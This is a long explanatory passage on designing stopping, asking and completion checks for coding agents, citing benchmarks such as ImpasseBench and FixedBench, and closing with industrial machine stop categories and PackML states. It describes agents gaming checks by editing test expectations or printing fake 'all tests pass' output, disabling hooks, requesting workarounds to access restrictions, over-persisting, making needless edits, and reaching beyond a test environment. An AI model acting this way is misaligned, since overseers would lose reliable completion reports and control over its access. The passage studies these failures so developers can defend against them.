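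Liu planted the faults, so the controller's 40 in 66 is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents stop early. The tasks were artificial, the agents all used one model setup, and Liu reports no independent replication. The method also covers only answers that the verifier can recompute with a fixed list of operations, such as sums, rankings and comparisons. A developer might apply the same idea to the discount run by requiring the agent to cite a successful test run from after its last edit.

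### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change a completion check can pass it without finishing the work, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose a test expects a $100 order with a 10% discount to cost $90, but the faulty code applies the discount twice and returns $81. An agent under pressure to make the tests pass might decide that the test is out of date and change the expected price to $81. The tests then pass, the hook lets the turn end, and customers still get the discount twice.

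The agent may also be able to edit the script that runs the tests, or the settings that tell the harness to use it. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can disable hooks, though hooks in an organization's centrally managed settings keep running unless someone disables them there too. A ConfigChange hook can keep edited user or project settings from taking effect during a session. But it responds only to changes in settings and skill files, so it would not protect a separate script that a Stop hook runs.

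The script and the original tests are safer where the agent's account can't write to them. Before the final check, the harness can copy the agent's code into a clean directory and restore the original tests there. If the task requires new tests, a person or a separate reviewer can approve them.

Evidence needs the same protection. The `/goal` evaluator reads a conversation that the agent largely writes. Even a genuine tool result can mislead. For example, the command `echo "all tests pass"` prints those words without testing anything. In Liu's design, an adapter (trusted software outside the agent) builds the ledger from the tool calls. The digests reveal changes to a record, but not whether the adapter made it up.

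Anthropic recommends having a fresh model review the work so that the agent isn't grading itself. The reviewer sees the changes and the criteria, but not the reasoning behind the changes. Anthropic also advises asking the agent to show the command it ran and the output, because reviewing these is quicker than repeating the work.

### When the check is wrong

A check that the agent can't change can still test the wrong thing. If the shop's tests cover discount codes but not loyalty discounts, an agent can pass them all with half of the bug still there. Liu's verifier has the same weakness, since it can't require an answer that the contract leaves out.

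A check that is too strict keeps an agent working after the task is done. In Liu's experiment, the language model that read the full log caught more early stops than the controller, but it blocked 21 of the 66 finished runs from ending. It also produced the fewest supported answers of the four methods. Anthropic similarly warns that a reviewer model asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. An agent that acts on every finding may add needless code and tests to a fix that was already correct. Anthropic suggests limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

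Sometimes the agent can't satisfy the check, for example because the tests need a database it can't reach. The `/goal` evaluator can end such a run by declaring the condition impossible, but it could also mistakenly end a task that the agent could have finished. The experimental hooks that start a second agent can't declare a condition impossible, so they rely on the cap or another limit to end the run.

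The developer can catch some of these problems before leaving for the night. The check should fail on the shop's original code, which still has the bug, and pass on a version known to be correct. If no correct version exists yet, the developer can at least confirm that the check fails for the expected reason, not because of a missing password. If the evaluator uses a language model, the developer needs to test it on several examples of finished and unfinished work, counting wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately.

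If the agent's report still contradicts the check's result when the limit is reached, the harness should record the run as unverified and keep the check's last output. Either the code or the check could be at fault, and marking the run as a success or a failure would hide one of those possibilities.

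## Deciding whether to go on, ask or stop

Telling an agent to keep working, or blocking the end of its turn until a test passes, only helps if the agent can finish the task. Sometimes it can't, because it lacks write access or only the developer knows what a shop's discount rules should be. An agent over-persists if it continues after its own evidence shows that it cannot succeed without outside help. It makes a premature handoff if it asks for help before reasonably trying to diagnose the problem or recover from it.

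### Four questions at each obstacle

When something blocks the agent, the right response mostly depends on four questions:

1. Can the agent still make progress, by retrying, looking for the cause or working on another part of the task?
2. Do the request and the agent's permissions authorize the next step? A command can work without being one that the developer has allowed.
3. Can someone undo the step if it turns out to be wrong?
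4. Can anyone answer a question, and how soon?

In the discount run, with the developer asleep, the answers could lead to any of these actions:

| Obstacle | What the agent can establish | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|
| The test server refuses one connection | A retry is harmless and may work | Retry and continue |
| The request doesn't cover loyalty discounts | Either rule is easy to change later | State an assumption and continue |
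| The agent can't read the test files | It can still fix the code, but not test it | Save the fix and report it as untested |
| The source folder is read-only | No permitted step will complete the fix | Stop and ask for write access |
| The bug undercharged 300 past customers | Charging them now goes beyond the request and is hard to reverse | Leave the orders alone and ask |
| The bug is already gone | There is nothing to fix | Report this and leave the code unchanged |

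An agent should check that it is authorized to act before it weighs the downsides of going on, asking or stopping. If the developer has not allowed it to charge customers, it should not charge them, even if it is very likely to have the right amounts.

### What agents do when they are stuck

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether agents respond to obstacles in this way. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python code repositories and adds one of 12 blockers to the environment. The blockers fall into four groups:

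- Six persistent barriers need outside help. They are a read-only filesystem, a full disk, source code the agent can't read, source code it can't change, a missing software package, and a sandbox (the isolated environment where commands run) that fails early and stays down.
- Three blockers prevent testing but leave useful work possible. The tests are unreadable, the Python installation is damaged, or the sandbox fails after the agent has edited the code. The agent should save its work and report that it is unverified.
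- Two temporary faults go away if the agent retries. One call to Git, the version-control program, fails once, or the sandbox fails twice.
- In the last condition, someone has already fixed the bug, so the agent should report that and change nothing.

Eight models attempted each task with each applicable blocker and without one. They did this once with basic tools and once with an added tool for requesting help, which produced 19,371 usable trajectories (records of runs). Each run could last up to 80 steps. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could end honestly by calling `task_complete` with `verified=false`.

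To distinguish reasonable effort from over-persistence, the researchers located the step at which each agent had sufficient evidence of its situation. A program compared the log with a description of the blocker, which the agent never saw. In simplified form, the rule for the infrastructure faults that don't clear by themselves is:

```
sufficient evidence =
    enough failures in a row     (1 for a read-only filesystem,
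                                  3 for a lost sandbox)
    AND a sign of the cause      (for example, who owns the file)
    AND a failed recovery attempt
                                 (only for a missing package)
```

For the lost sandbox, the rule requires three failures before an agent gives up, because the temporary fault returns the same error twice before clearing. After two failures, the agent can't know whether the fault is temporary or the sandbox is lost. Three failures don't prove that repair is impossible, and an agent could reasonably try another idea or two after the third.

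Most agents tried far more than that. Under persistent barriers and with only the basic tools, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs but still used up their budget in 33.5%. On average, they had the evidence after about 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only about one run in five ended within ten steps of that point. The 80-step limit was not unusually tight, since 98.5% of runs with no blocker or a temporary fault finished within it.

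The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Stopped by a limit, basic tools | Stopped by a limit, with help tool | Runs with an unsafe request, basic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 0.6% |
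| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An unsafe request here is an attempt to get around an access restriction or weaken the existing tests, whether or not it succeeds. Chen and colleagues found that whenever an agent made such a request under a persistent barrier, it already had sufficient evidence, and they conclude that over-persistence drives this behavior. The timing alone is weak support for that conclusion, because agents usually had the evidence by about the eighth step and had little reason to look for a workaround before something blocked them.

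Of the models tested, Haiku used up its budget most often but rarely made an unsafe request, whereas Sol never reached a limit but made unsafe requests in 4.1% of runs. An operator can't rely on a step limit to prevent unsafe requests, because an agent may make one well before the limit.

### A tool for asking, and a reminder to use it

The added tool, `escalate_to_human`, ends the run and files a ticket that describes the obstacle and requests help. The agents were instructed to use it for persistent environment problems they couldn't resolve.

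The researchers measured the tool's effect on 4,271 pairs of runs, one with the tool and one without, in which the agent had sufficient evidence both times. With the tool, the share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. (The 33.5% given earlier covers all the basic runs under persistent barriers, including those without sufficient evidence.) The average number of calls the agent made after it had sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

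The agents didn't find the evidence any sooner with the tool, so the tool seems to have changed what they did with the information. But the tool and its instructions were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The basic option's name, `task_complete`, may also have mattered. An agent that couldn't edit any files had to use that option to stop, though `escalate_to_human` describes the situation better.

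The tool also produced ten premature handoffs, nine by Terra and one by Kimi. In these runs, the sandbox failed temporarily and the agent asked for help without submitting a fix, although the sandbox recovered after two failed calls. Terra gave up too soon in about 9% of its 102 runs with this fault. Its success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop did not meet the paper's strict significance threshold. For these faults, the harness could retry the call itself before showing the agent an error.

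Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of runs under persistent barriers and usually reported unverified completion instead. For this model, the researchers added a harness monitor that looks for patterns in the tool results, such as a denied edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. When the monitor finds one, it gives the agent a partly completed ticket and a reminder to consider what work is still possible, but the agent can ignore both.

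The researchers also tested the monitor on 102 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. This time a script removed the blocker as soon as the agent asked for help, so the agent could continue with its remaining steps. The monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share in which it went on to solve the task from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without a blocker, the success rate was almost the same without the monitor (50.3%) as with it (49.0%).

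More than half of the blocked runs still did not ask for help, and the researchers tested the monitor on only one model. The script also answered requests for help immediately, whereas if a developer doesn't see the ticket until nine in the morning, the work can't resume until then.

A request for help also has to give the recipient enough information to act on. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets without seeing which model had written them, and judged 74.1% sufficient and the rest partly sufficient. Nearly all the tickets named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out some of the agent's own progress, such as what it had already fixed or tested. Kimi filed tickets in 82.0% of runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were rated sufficient. Terra's own tickets received the highest ratings (92.1% sufficient). They may have been better, but Terra may also rate its own writing style more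 highly, even with the names hidden.

### Working on after the task is done

Agents also keep working on tasks they have already solved. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. Termination lag is the number of steps between the first correct version and the end of the run. If the code is first correct at step 30 and the agent stops at step 46, the lag is 16 steps, or 35% of the run.

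That is close to the median for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the median lag was 10 steps and 54% of the run, and for GPT-6 Luna it was 6 steps and 36%. These figures cover only runs that ended with a correct fix. In most settings, agents spent about half or more of the extra steps on checks such as running tests, and rarely edited the code again. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong answer.

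The agents couldn't see the benchmark's tests, so at step 30 they had no way of knowing that the fix was correct, and the half of the work that came after wasn't necessarily wasted. Cim and colleagues measure how much an agent with perfect knowledge could save, which is more than any real stopping rule could.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, used a signal the agent does have, which is whether the repository's tests pass when it runs them. They studied about 6,000 runs by eight open models. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of such runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, the agent then submitted the code it already had in 80% to 87% of these runs.

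Ending the run at the first passing test would have saved about a quarter of the cost but solved up to 3.9 percentage points fewer tasks. In a repeat of the experiment, waiting until the same code had passed twice saved 22.8% of the cost and solved 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than two points, the researchers' limit for an acceptable rule. Passing tests are also imperfect evidence that a task is solved, since about 30% of the runs with a passing test failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

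The loss from stopping early depends on what the agent would have done next:

loss = share of runs stopped × share of those that would change the code later × net repairs per change

Suppose a rule stops 80 of 100 runs, 40% of those would have changed the code later, and each change produces on average 0.08 more repairs than breakages. The rule then reduces the number of solved tasks by about 2.6 (80 × 0.4 × 0.08). If only 10% would have changed the code, the reduction is about 0.6. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more working fixes than they produced, so stopping early increased the number of solved tasks. An operator can use ordinary logs to measure how many runs the rule stops and what share would have changed the code later, but needs reliable tests to measure the net repairs per change.

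Simply asking the agent whether it was done worked poorly. Asked at its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, the code usually already passed the hidden tests.

### Changing code that needs no change

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, which gives agents 200 reports of bugs that have already been fixed. Such reports are ordinary in software maintenance, where several people may report the same bug. The agent should leave the program as it is, although it may add tests or documentation. Across five models, agents changed the program anyway in 35% to 65% of cases.

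The wording of the request had a large effect on how often the agents correctly left the code alone:

| Request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone about equally often with the last two requests, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs, but only the request that described making no change as acceptable led it to leave the code alone far more often. As with the escalation tool, an agent that had the relevant information was more likely to act on it when the instructions named stopping as an option. More reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

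Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, but another of their experiments fits that description less well. They gave the agents 150 tasks in which an earlier fix was incorrect and the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet made no change in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in about 77%. Both left broken code alone at least as often as correct code. The two sets of tasks differ somewhat, but the results suggest that the agents have trouble judging whether a fix works, in addition to any preference for acting. When the request offered an alternative to fixing, they left the broken code unchanged even more often, in 81.3% and 93.6% of cases respectively.

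One of ImpasseBench's 12 conditions tested the same situation. Agents correctly reported that there was no bug and left the code unchanged in only 10.7% of runs without the escalation tool and 11.5% with it. A tool for requesting help is of little use to an agent that has nothing to fix.

### Whether training for completion is the cause

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards coding agents for finishing tasks, so the agents keep trying after an obstacle has made finishing impossible. They cite the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents reached beyond their test environment, as a prominent example, although their experiment does not examine that case. Gloaguen and colleagues say needless edits likely have a similar cause, since most training tasks require a change to the code. Neither group trained a model to test its explanation.

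In the ImpasseBench results, models from the same family behaved alike, even when one was much better at coding than the other. Both GPT-5.6 models stopped on their own in every run, and the Qwen models did so in nearly every run, while both Gemini models often ran out of steps. This pattern suggests that whether a model stops on its own depends more on its developer's training choices than on its coding ability.

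But all eight models had presumably learned to complete tasks, and four of them almost never exhausted their budget, so rewarding completion can't be enough to cause the problem. The difference might come from the mix of training tasks, or from whether some of them reward an honest report of failure, but developers publish too little about their training for anyone to check.

The best causal evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.6-27B further on its own runs, cut off once the same code had passed its tests twice. Across six repetitions of the training, the average cost on new tasks fell by 30.0%, and the share of tasks solved fell by 1.2 percentage points. Further training on the same runs without the cuts did not reduce the cost. When the researchers cut the runs at random points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

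This shows that examples of when to stop can change when a model stops, but not that rewarding completion caused the late stopping. These agents also had passing tests and were not blocked by a locked folder. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on coding tasks, one only on solvable tasks and the other on a mixture that rewards well-timed requests for help. None of the works cited here reports such an experiment.

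The earlier hypothesis about training on conversations is also untested. Both hypotheses could be true of the same model, with one kind of training making early stops more likely and the other late ones. Until someone varies the training, it is too easy to explain each stop by whichever hypothesis fits it.

### What developers tell their agents

Developers' guides mostly discourage early stops. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6.2 to have a "bias towards action" and not to second-guess itself. Its suggested text also lets the model stop when it is "concretely blocked", so the advice conflicts less with the ImpasseBench results than it first appears to. Both sides agree that a blocked agent should stop, but OpenAI's guide relies on the model to recognize when it is blocked, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that agents need a dedicated tool and sometimes a reminder.

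No published test settles this for current models. ImpasseBench did not test GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.1 or the guides' persistence prompts. FixedBench gives some reason for caution, because even a mild instruction to edit the code made needless changes more common. An operator who tells an agent to persist should also give it an explicit way to report that it is blocked or that there is nothing to do.

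OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bases the decision on the risk of misunderstanding. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. It should take extra care with tool calls that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If it can't carry out one instruction, it should say so and try to follow the others, refusing only if there is no way to proceed. For the blocked discount run, this would mean fixing whatever the agent can reach and reporting the rest.

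Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the original request. If it needs the user's input, it should ask its question and end its turn. Before it restarts a service, deletes something or changes settings, the guide also advises it to check that the evidence supports that specific action, since a symptom it recognizes may have a different cause this time. If the user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud, the model should report its findings without applying a fix. This is another reason to state in an overnight request that the agent may change the code.

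### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

Once the agent is sure that it may take either of two steps, it can weigh the delay from asking against the risk of guessing wrong. Suppose it doesn't know whether the shop's loyalty discounts should combine with discount codes. If it asks at 1 a.m. and the developer answers at nine, it loses eight hours, whereas guessing carries a 20% chance of being wrong.

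expected cost of guessing = chance of error × cost of an error

| | Cost of asking | Expected cost of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The step can be undone, and redoing it takes 3 hours | 8 hours | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours |
| The step can't be undone, and an error costs 100 hours | 8 hours | 0.2 × 100 = 20 hours |

The agent should guess on the reversible step and ask about the irreversible one. On the reversible step, waiting overnight for an answer loses more time than an error would, even if the error were certain. On the irreversible step, asking loses less time on average whenever the chance of error is above 8%. At a 20% chance of error, guessing and asking lose the same amount of time on average if an error sets the work back 40 hours.

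The answer can change during the day. If the developer replies within ten minutes, asking loses about 0.17 hours, compared with an expected 0.6 hours for the reversible guess. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a three-hour error is above about 6%. Once the developer is back, the operator should therefore remove the overnight instruction that nobody is available.

The risk of error also grows with each guess. With five independent guesses, each with a 20% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If each error spoils three hours of work, the expected rework is still only three hours. But a single overnight wait could settle all the open questions, so with 14 such guesses, asking loses less time on average than guessing. If later work builds on an early guess, asking saves time with fewer guesses, because one error then spoils more than three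 hours of work.

The comparison gives an idle hour and an hour of rework equal weight, but rework may be worse because it can take up the developer's time, while an idle agent uses few resources. If the developer considers an idle hour less than 7.5% as bad as an hour of rework, waiting is better than even the reversible guess. A deadline in the morning would make idle time worse and so favor guessing.

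The estimate of three hours of rework also assumes that someone notices the error. If the agent mentions its assumption only in the middle of a long report, the wrong rule may reach customers and take much longer to fix. The agent's own estimate of the chance of error may also be poor. An operator can make a better one from past runs. If the developer reversed 10 of the last 50 stated assumptions, 20% is a reasonable starting point for similar decisions.

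An average is also a poor guide when one error would be disastrous. At a 5% chance of error, guessing on the irreversible step loses five hours on average, while waiting loses eight. A developer might still rather lose eight hours every time than 100 hours once in 20 runs.

Often the best option is to make the step reversible. If the agent needs to convert the shop's order records and is allowed to copy them first, it can work on the copy. An error might then waste three hours instead of 100, and the agent can continue without waking anyone. Sending an email to customers can't be made reversible this way.

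### Questions that let the work continue

The comparison above assumes that the agent does nothing while it waits, but it usually has other work it can do. If it can fill six of the eight hours with tasks that don't depend on the answer, it is idle for only two. Asking about the irreversible step is then better than guessing whenever the chance of error is above 2%.

With an ordinary tool call, the model's turn pauses until the result arrives, so a tool that asks a question blocks the agent until someone replies. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains how GPT-6 Astra and later models can continue after making a call. The developer marks a tool with `async: true` and defines one for questions, which OpenAI's example names `request_user_input_async`. In the discount run, it would work like this:

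1. The agent calls the tool with the question "Should loyalty discounts combine with discount codes?" and a label for it, such as `loyalty_rule_1`.
2. The harness shows the question to the developer and records it as pending. It does not return a result yet.
3. The agent fixes the double discount, which doesn't depend on the answer, and runs the tests.
4. When it reaches the loyalty rule, it calls a second tool, `wait_for_tasks`, with the same label. This is an ordinary call, so the agent now waits.
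5. The developer answers, and the harness returns the answer as the result of the original question. It then reports that the wait is over.

The harness must not return "question displayed" in step 2, because the model would receive that text as the result of its question before anyone had answered. OpenAI also notes that asynchronous execution doesn't hold a response open until the user replies. The response may end while the question is pending, and the harness has to make a new request when the answer arrives. A harness that ends the run at the first response without an ordinary tool call could therefore discard the question.

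Step 4 can also leave the run waiting all night. If a harness lets questions expire, OpenAI advises returning an explicit result saying there was no answer, so the model can decide what to do. The developer might set the limit at 30 minutes and tell the agent how to handle each kind of step after that. The agent should never treat silence as permission, but it could write the loyalty rule on a stated assumption, since the rule is easy to change, and leave past orders alone until morning.

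Codex already has questions of this kind in its terminal interface. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a countdown that appears on each new question and disappears when the user starts to answer. The user can also skip a question. Codex disables answering and skipping while the conversation is unavailable, to keep outdated replies from reaching the agent.

Anthropic's simpler `send_to_user` tool only carries messages from the agent to the user. The harness displays each message word for word, the tool returns an acknowledgment without a reply from the user, and the turn continues. Anthropic intends the tool for progress updates, partial results and replies to questions the user asks during the run. An agent could also use it to tell the developer, "I'm assuming loyalty discounts don't combine with codes." The harness would then need another way to pass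 on any correction, such as adding a new user message to the conversation.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 rarely calls `send_to_user` unless the standing instructions tell it when to. Before relying on either kind of tool overnight, the developer can give the agent a task with one detail deliberately left out and check whether the question appears, whether other work continues, and what the agent does when nobody replies.

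## How industrial machines stop, hold and restart

When a factory machine stops, a shaft may still be spinning or a heavy part may be hanging in the air, whereas a software agent's files usually stay as they are while it waits for an answer. Engineers therefore decide, when they design the machine, how it will slow down, whether its motors will keep their power, and what has to happen before it moves again.

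### The three stop categories

The common reference is IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It sorts stops by what happens to the power of the actuators, the motors and other parts that create movement. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions:

| Category | Power while the machine slows down | Power after it has stopped |
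|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off |
| 1 | On, for a controlled stop | Off |
| 2 | On, for a controlled stop | On |

The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

A category 0 stop needs no working software or motor control, so little can prevent it. But the motor loses power and can't brake. According to Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, it either runs down uncontrolled or is slowed by a mechanical device. Suppose a heavy roller turns ten times a second and friction alone slows it by half a turn per second every second. It takes 20 seconds and another 100 turns to stop. If a powered motor brakes the roller ten times as hard, it stops in 2 seconds and 10 turns. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a manual for motor drives, warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts.

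A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake, so it depends on the drive (the electronics that control the motor), which may be the part that has failed. A timer limits this risk. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, describes category 1 as a controlled stop with a delayed power cut. If the roller normally stops in two seconds and the timer cuts the power after three, a faulty drive can keep the roller turning at full speed for at most three seconds before the roller starts to coast.

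Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as an emergency stop. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, and only the control system keeps them from moving. If a fault in that system led someone to press the emergency button, the same fault could set the machine moving again. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on the machine. Control Design recommends category 1 because an emergency calls for a quick stop, which is right for the roller. For a small fan that stops almost immediately, category 0 is simpler and works just as well.

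### An arm that holds a heavy part

If a robot arm is using an electromagnet to hold a 20 kg casting 1.5 meters above the floor, cutting all the power drops the casting. It lands after √(2 × 1.5 / 9.81) ≈ 0.55 seconds, at about 5.4 meters per second, which gives a person underneath almost no time to move. If only the motors hold up the arm, the arm comes down too.

Robots can be designed to hold their position and their load without power. Their joints commonly have brakes that a spring closes and an electric current keeps open, so a power failure closes them. A gripper can also use a spring or a permanent magnet to keep its grip when the current stops. Sudden braking can still jolt a part loose if the arm is moving fast. A category 1 stop is gentler because the motors slow the arm first, then the brakes engage, and then the power goes off.

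Category 2 suits short waits, such as when a person loads the next part. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a stop in which the arm stays on its planned path and the drives keep their power once it has stopped. The arm can then continue at once, but a control fault could also move it while someone is close. Monitored standstill reduces this danger by using a safety function, separate from the program that moves the arm, to check the arm's position. If the arm moves more than a small permitted amount, the safety function cuts the power and the brakes close. ISO (2025) includes monitored standstill among the safety functions in ISO 10218-1, its standard for industrial robots.

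The brakes also need checking, because a worn brake may let the arm sink slowly after the power is off, when the motors can no longer correct it.

### Protective stops in the 2025 robot standard

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, while a safety device triggers a protective stop, for example when a sensor detects someone entering the robot's working area. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* gives this example and lets the installer choose category 0 or category 1 for either kind of stop.

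The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes both protective stops and emergency stops mandatory, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee. The standard grades how reliably each safety function has to work, on a scale of performance levels from a (lowest) to e. By default, a protective stop has to reach level d and an emergency stop level c. The protective stop has the stricter requirement because it is often the main thing keeping a moving arm away from a person and has to work without anyone noticing the danger, while an emergency stop is a backup that depends on someone reaching a button in time.

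The previous edition, from 2011, required level d for all safety-related control functions. Designers can now depart from the default for a particular function if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard form a new class, for which level b is usually enough.

Some robots also have an enabling switch, which a person holds while working near the arm. Letting go triggers a protective stop. The standard limits reduced speed to 250 mm per second, so an arm that takes 0.2 seconds to stop travels at most 5 cm in that time.

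A table in CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European edition of the standard, matches the clause on protective stops to the European legal requirement for an operational stop, in which the actuators keep their power and the control system monitors the standstill. This suggests that a protective stop may leave the motors on if something checks that the arm stays still.

The new edition also adds a normal stop for situations such as the end of a shift. This stop should not release the load unintentionally. IBF Solutions says it is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Pressing the emergency stop every evening adds wear to the brakes if it triggers a category 0 stop, and makes a real emergency harder to find in the log.

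### Held, suspended, stopped and aborted

A stopped machine also has to signal to the rest of the production line why it isn't running. Many packaging machines do this with PackML, a shared set of machine states and data names defined in the technical report ISA-TR88.00.02. According to Food Engineering's *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?*, the responsible committee approved an edition of the report in 2015, and a 2022 update revised the diagram of the states.

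State names ending in "-ing" generally mark steps that the machine carries out and then leaves, as when Holding leads to Held. The OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, part of a standard for communication between machines, defines most of the states below. The definition of Aborting comes from *PackML从会到不会* (2026), a Chinese engineering blog.

| State | What triggers it | What has to happen before production resumes |
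|---|---|---|
| Held | A condition inside the machine, such as a low supply of labels | The condition clears or an operator gives the Unhold command |
| Suspended | A condition outside the machine, such as a fault in the next machine | The outside condition clears, usually with no operator involved |
| Stopped | A stop command | A Reset command, a check for remaining errors, then a Start command |
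| Aborted | An abort command, typically after a serious fault | Someone clears the fault, which leads to Stopped, followed by Reset and Start |

On a bottling line, a filler might pass bottles to a labeler, which passes them to a packer. If the labeler runs low on labels, it becomes Held. The filler then has nowhere to send its bottles, so it is "blocked" and becomes Suspended. The packer receives no bottles, so it is "starved" and also becomes Suspended. Only the labeler needs an operator. Once someone loads a new roll and the labeler restarts, the other two machines can resume by themselves.

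A material shortage can be an internal or external condition, depending on how the material reaches the machine. An operator loads labels into the labeler, so running low on them is internal. Bottles come from another machine, so a shortage of them is external. If the labeler reported its empty roll as Suspended, it would keep waiting because nobody would know to replace the roll. If the packer reported a bottle shortage as Held, an operator would come and find nothing to repair.

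The distinction also shows where an improvement would help. If the packer spends 10 minutes of a shift Held and 90 minutes Suspended, a more reliable packer would recover at most 10 minutes, because the other 90 depend on the rest of the line. In Automation World's *PackML and Machine-to-Machine Communication*, the chairman of OMAC, which manages PackML, tells factory operators that Held, Suspended, Blocked and Starved are four key states for managing line flow.

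Simple machines may not make this distinction. According to *PackML从会到不会*, the standard's minimum states are Stopped, Idle, Execute (normal running) and Aborted. A machine with only these four cannot report whether it is waiting for bottles or for an operator.

A machine can also develop an internal fault while Suspended. The 2015 report has no direct transition from Suspended to Held, but the OPC Foundation has added one in anticipation of a future revision. Without that transition, the packer could still show that it was waiting for bottles when it also needed a repair.

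Restarting from Aborted or Stopped takes more steps than restarting from the other two states because the machine's earlier conditions may no longer hold. During Resetting, the machine tries to clear any remaining errors and should make no hazardous movement. If that works, it becomes Idle and waits for a Start command. OPC Foundation's *StateMachines Overview* gives Aborted as the initial state of the whole system. A machine that begins there after a power failure has to go through the full sequence instead of continuing from where it was.

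Guards and protective stops have to keep people safe in every state, because none of these state names means that the machine is safe to reach into. A Held or Suspended machine may run through its movements without making anything, and a Suspended one may start production again with no warning from an operator.

### Detecting a stalled motor or a jammed conveyor

A machine can stall while its controller is still commanding the motor to run. To detect this, the controller compares the command with a measured response, such as current, speed, position or the time a box takes to reach a sensor.

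Current is useful because a motor draws more of it when something holds the shaft. For a simple direct-current motor running steadily:

current = (supply voltage − voltage generated by the turning motor) ÷ resistance

A 24-volt motor with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 4 amperes at normal speed, when it generates 20 volts against the supply. If a box jams the belt it drives and stops the motor, the generated voltage falls to zero and the current rises to 24 amperes. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, from 16 watts to 576, so the controller has to cut the power before the motor burns out. The motor also draws a high current briefly at every normal start, because it isn't turning yet. The controller therefore has to ignore the first fraction of a second, or it will report a stall each time.

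Monitoring only the motor's current can miss a jam, because if the belt slips on its roller, the motor may turn normally while the boxes stand still. A light sensor further along the belt can detect this. At 0.5 meters per second, a box should cover 3 meters in 6 seconds. If normal travel times range from 5.5 to 7 seconds, a time limit of 8 seconds leaves a small margin. A limit of 6.1 seconds would stop the line for boxes that were moving normally. If a box arrived every two seconds, a limit of 60 seconds would let about 26 more boxes pile up than the 8-second limit would.

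Several measurements together help to locate the fault:

| Command | Response | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run | No rotation and very high current | A jam or a seized bearing |
| Run | No rotation and no current | A broken wire or a tripped circuit breaker |
| Run | Normal rotation and unusually low current | A broken belt or coupling |
| Run | Normal rotation and current, but a late box | A slipping belt or a box caught on the side |
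| Run | No speed reading, but boxes arrive on time | A faulty speed sensor |
| Stay still | The position changes | A slipping brake |

Robot joints and other precise machines use position in the same way. The controller calculates where the joint should be at each moment and subtracts its actual position. A small difference is normal because the joint lags slightly behind the command. If the difference keeps growing or passes a set limit, something is obstructing the joint or the motor is too weak for the load.

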